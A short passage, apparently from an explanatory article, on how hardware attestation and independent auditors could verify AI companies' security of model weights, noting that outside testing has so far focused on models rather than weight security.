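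Hardware could supply some of the evidence automatically. A chip with the features that Thiergart and colleagues want could produce a signed record showing that it runs only approved code. An auditor could inspect the code once in private, and outsiders could later check that the signature still matched. These checks would work between audits, when a company might otherwise relax its controls. But they would cover only the machines that took part, so the auditor would still have to look for other copies of the weights.

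So far, outsiders have tested the companies' models much more openly than their security. Neither METR's review nor the published scores of safety frameworks involved a test of weight security. Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get, but it is unclear whether they will examine weight security. A proposal is due on December 15, 2026, for how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.
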